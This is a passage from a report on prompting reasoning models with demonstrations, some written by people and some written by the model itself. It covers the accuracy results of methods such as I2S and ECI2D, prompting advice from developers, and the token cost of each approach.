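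Those models had to be told to reason step by step. Reasoning models write long chains of thought without being asked, usually because they were trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Wang and colleagues found that similar examples lowered these models' scores on AIME 2025. Scores on GPQA fell less, by 1 to 5 points with one example and 4 to 8 with three. Unfamiliar style can't fully explain the losses, because the examples came from DeepSeek-R1 and two of the five models had been trained on its output.

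Besides copying steps that don't apply, the models sometimes missed the useful part of an example. In one case, the example listed every pair of neighbours that a rule excluded. The test question was about choosing from 16 chairs without choosing three consecutive chairs. The right approach was to list the excluded groups of three, but the model ruled out all adjacent pairs.

Wang and colleagues first tried a simple fix, in which the model reasons with the example in its prompt but writes the final answer without it. This recovered part of the loss. Their full method, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), turns the example into something close to a self-written instruction:

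1. The model compares the example's question with the test question and lists similarities and differences.
2. From this comparison and the example's solution, it writes down which techniques should carry over.
3. It solves the test question with these notes, but without the example.

An extended version of I2S then has the model revise its reasoning. On AIME 2025, I2S raised GPT-4.1's score from 34.0% to 48.0%, a gain of about four of the 30 problems. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, gained only 2.7 points on AIME 2025 and 1.7 on GPQA. The extended version raised the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output by 12.0 points on AIME 2025 and 4.8 on GPQA. The method makes several extra calls to the model, so some of these gains may come from the extra computation.

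### Self-written demonstrations in reasoning models

Direct tests of self-written demonstrations in reasoning models are rare. Ye and colleagues ran one on school word problems, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B. All the self-written demonstrations reached the known correct answer, and ECI2D also checked that the method in each one worked on similar questions.

| Model and test set | Phrase only | Human-written | Self-written, known answers | ECI2D |
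|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B, GSM8K | 80.26% | 82.26% | 88.44% | 92.04% |
| R1-Distill-7B, SVAMP | 81.60% | 84.80% | 88.40% | 92.40% |
| R1-Distill-7B, hardest GSM-Symbolic | 66.08% | 72.72% | 78.24% | 79.72% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 87.88% | 84.42% | 89.95% | 94.54% |
| Qwen3-8B, SVAMP | 80.00% | 74.60% | 89.60% | 93.20% |
| Qwen3-8B, hardest GSM-Symbolic | 70.16% | 72.48% | 80.52% | 82.24% |

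Self-written demonstrations beat the phrase alone by 2 to 12 points in every row. Human-written demonstrations lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 3.5 to 6.5 points on GSM8K, SVAMP and the standard version of GSM-Symbolic.

The self-written demonstrations did clearly better, but the two sets differed in more than who wrote them. For each test question, a search picked the most similar self-written demonstrations from a large pool, whereas the human-written ones were the same for every question. A fairer test would also retrieve human-written solutions by similarity.

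The baselines may also be too low. Ye and colleagues report 81.9% for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with the phrase alone, while Pushkin and colleagues got 90.9%. If the grading missed correct answers in an unexpected format, as Cheng and colleagues found elsewhere, some of the measured gain from demonstrations would come only from fixing the format. It is also unclear how much the models reasoned in each condition. Qwen3-8B scored 73.1% on GSM8K when it was supposed to answer directly, well above GPT-4o's 58.8% in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, so it probably wrote out some of its work anyway.

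The gains on word problems probably don't carry over to competition maths. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B did worse there with its own solutions that reached the right answer, and Wang and colleagues also found losses. Length may be another reason for the difference, since DeepSeek-R1's solutions are much longer than typical rationales for word problems.

For the strongest models of 2026, the closest evidence comes from SkillsBench, where self-written skills lowered the agents' pass rates.

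### What developers recommend

According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek was concerned that few-shot prompts might make its reasoning models less accurate, and evaluated them without demonstrations. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written when o3 and o4-mini were current, says that its reasoning models need different prompts from its GPT models. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its advice to "try zero shot first, then few shot if needed". A general help page from OpenAI recommends the same order, with further training of the model as a third step, so the advice isn't specific to reasoning models.

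Anthropic is more positive about examples. In March 2026, it described them in *Prompting best practices* as one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, and said that they improve accuracy and consistency. It advised varying them so that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns. The current version of the guide covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2. In the Japanese version, Anthropic recommends three to five examples and suggests that Claude can write more from an initial set. Anthropic is more cautious in *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026*, where it advises starting with one example and adding others only if the output still falls short.

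Anthropic's *Extended thinking tips* says that examples of how to think work well for models that reason at length before answering, but that letting the model choose its own approach may work better.

The companies disagree less than it seems. Anthropic recommends examples mainly to show what the output should look like, which is also the one benefit that Cheng and colleagues still found in strong models. Neither company's advice shows whether self-written examples improve reasoning.

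### Counting the tokens

The cost of a prompt depends on how many tokens the model reads and how many it writes. The tokens it writes usually cost more and take longer than the ones it reads.

The marble problem from *Auto-ICL* gives realistic lengths. The question has 42 words, the model's solution has about 100, and the general instruction for GSM8K has 84. At roughly four tokens for every three words, a question takes 55 tokens, a solution 135, a complete example 190, and the instruction 110.

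With five examples, each solved in a separate call, one test question then requires the following:

- To write the example questions, the model reads the test question (55 tokens) and writes five new ones (275).
- To solve them, it reads the five questions (275) and writes five solutions (675).
- To answer, it reads the five examples and the test question (1,005) and writes a solution (135).

In total, the model reads 1,335 tokens and writes 1,085. The next table compares this with the alternatives, leaving out the short requests in each prompt. The last column assumes that a token written costs five times as much as a token read.

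| Context | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost relative to the phrase alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase only | 55 | 135 | 1.0 |
| Instruction written once for 200 questions | 171 | 139 | 1.2 |
| Five retrieved examples | 1,005 | 135 | 2.3 |
| Five examples written in the same call as the answer | 55 | 1,085 | 7.5 |
| Five examples written in one separate call (SEC) | 1,060 | 1,085 | 8.9 |
| Five examples, each solved in its own call | 1,335 | 1,085 | 9.3 |
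| The same, with an instruction condensed from them | 2,395 | 1,195 | 11.5 |

The instruction adds few tokens per question because the model writes it only once. Its six preparatory calls use about 1,225 input tokens and 785 output tokens, or about 6 and 4 per question over 200 questions. Five self-written examples that serve a whole dataset, as in Auto-CoT, use about as many tokens per question as retrieved ones. The other methods use many more tokens because the model writes new examples for every question.

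Separate calls can still be faster than a single one, because the five example solutions don't depend on each other and the model can write them at the same time. It then has to write only 275 + 135 + 135 = 545 tokens in sequence, about half of the 1,085 in a single call.

Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on the gain. On GSM8K, analogical prompting raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy by 2 points over the phrase alone, which is 20 more right answers per 1,000 questions. By the estimates in the table, each additional right answer costs as much as about 325 ordinary zero-shot answers. With an 11-point gain, like text-davinci-003's, it would cost as much as about 60.

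The same money could also pay for about seven zero-shot answers to each question, and a script could then pick the most common one. Yasunaga and colleagues and Yang and colleagues compare their methods only with single zero-shot answers, so their results don't show which use of the money is better. Wan and colleagues made a fairer comparison in this respect by generating the same number of answers per question with every method, and COSP still beat zero-shot prompting on average.

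Another option is to use a stronger model. On the 50 Codeforces problems, GPT-3.5-turbo with a self-written tutorial and examples did about as well on a single attempt as GPT-4 did zero-shot. Self-written context can sometimes make up for a weaker model, although with so few problems the true difference between the two could easily be larger.

Searching for good demonstrations also costs money, but only once. Yang and colleagues compared Auto-ICL with DSPy, a framework that selects demonstrations by testing them on labelled examples. With a newer version of GPT-3.5-turbo, DSPy used 250 labelled examples and scored 81.0% on GSM8K, compared with 82.0% for generated context and 83.0% for the general instruction. With GPT-4-Turbo, DSPy scored 93.0%, generated context 90.0% and the general instruction 91.4%. None of these differences exceeds the margin of error, and the general instruction needed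 no labels.

If a reasoning model uses as many tokens on each of five self-written examples as on the test question, it writes at least six times as much as it would zero-shot. For a problem that takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, that means 50,000 extra tokens. Retrieved examples with full reasoning are long too, so Cheng and colleagues used at most four of DeepSeek-R1's solutions in a prompt, compared with eight ordinary ones.
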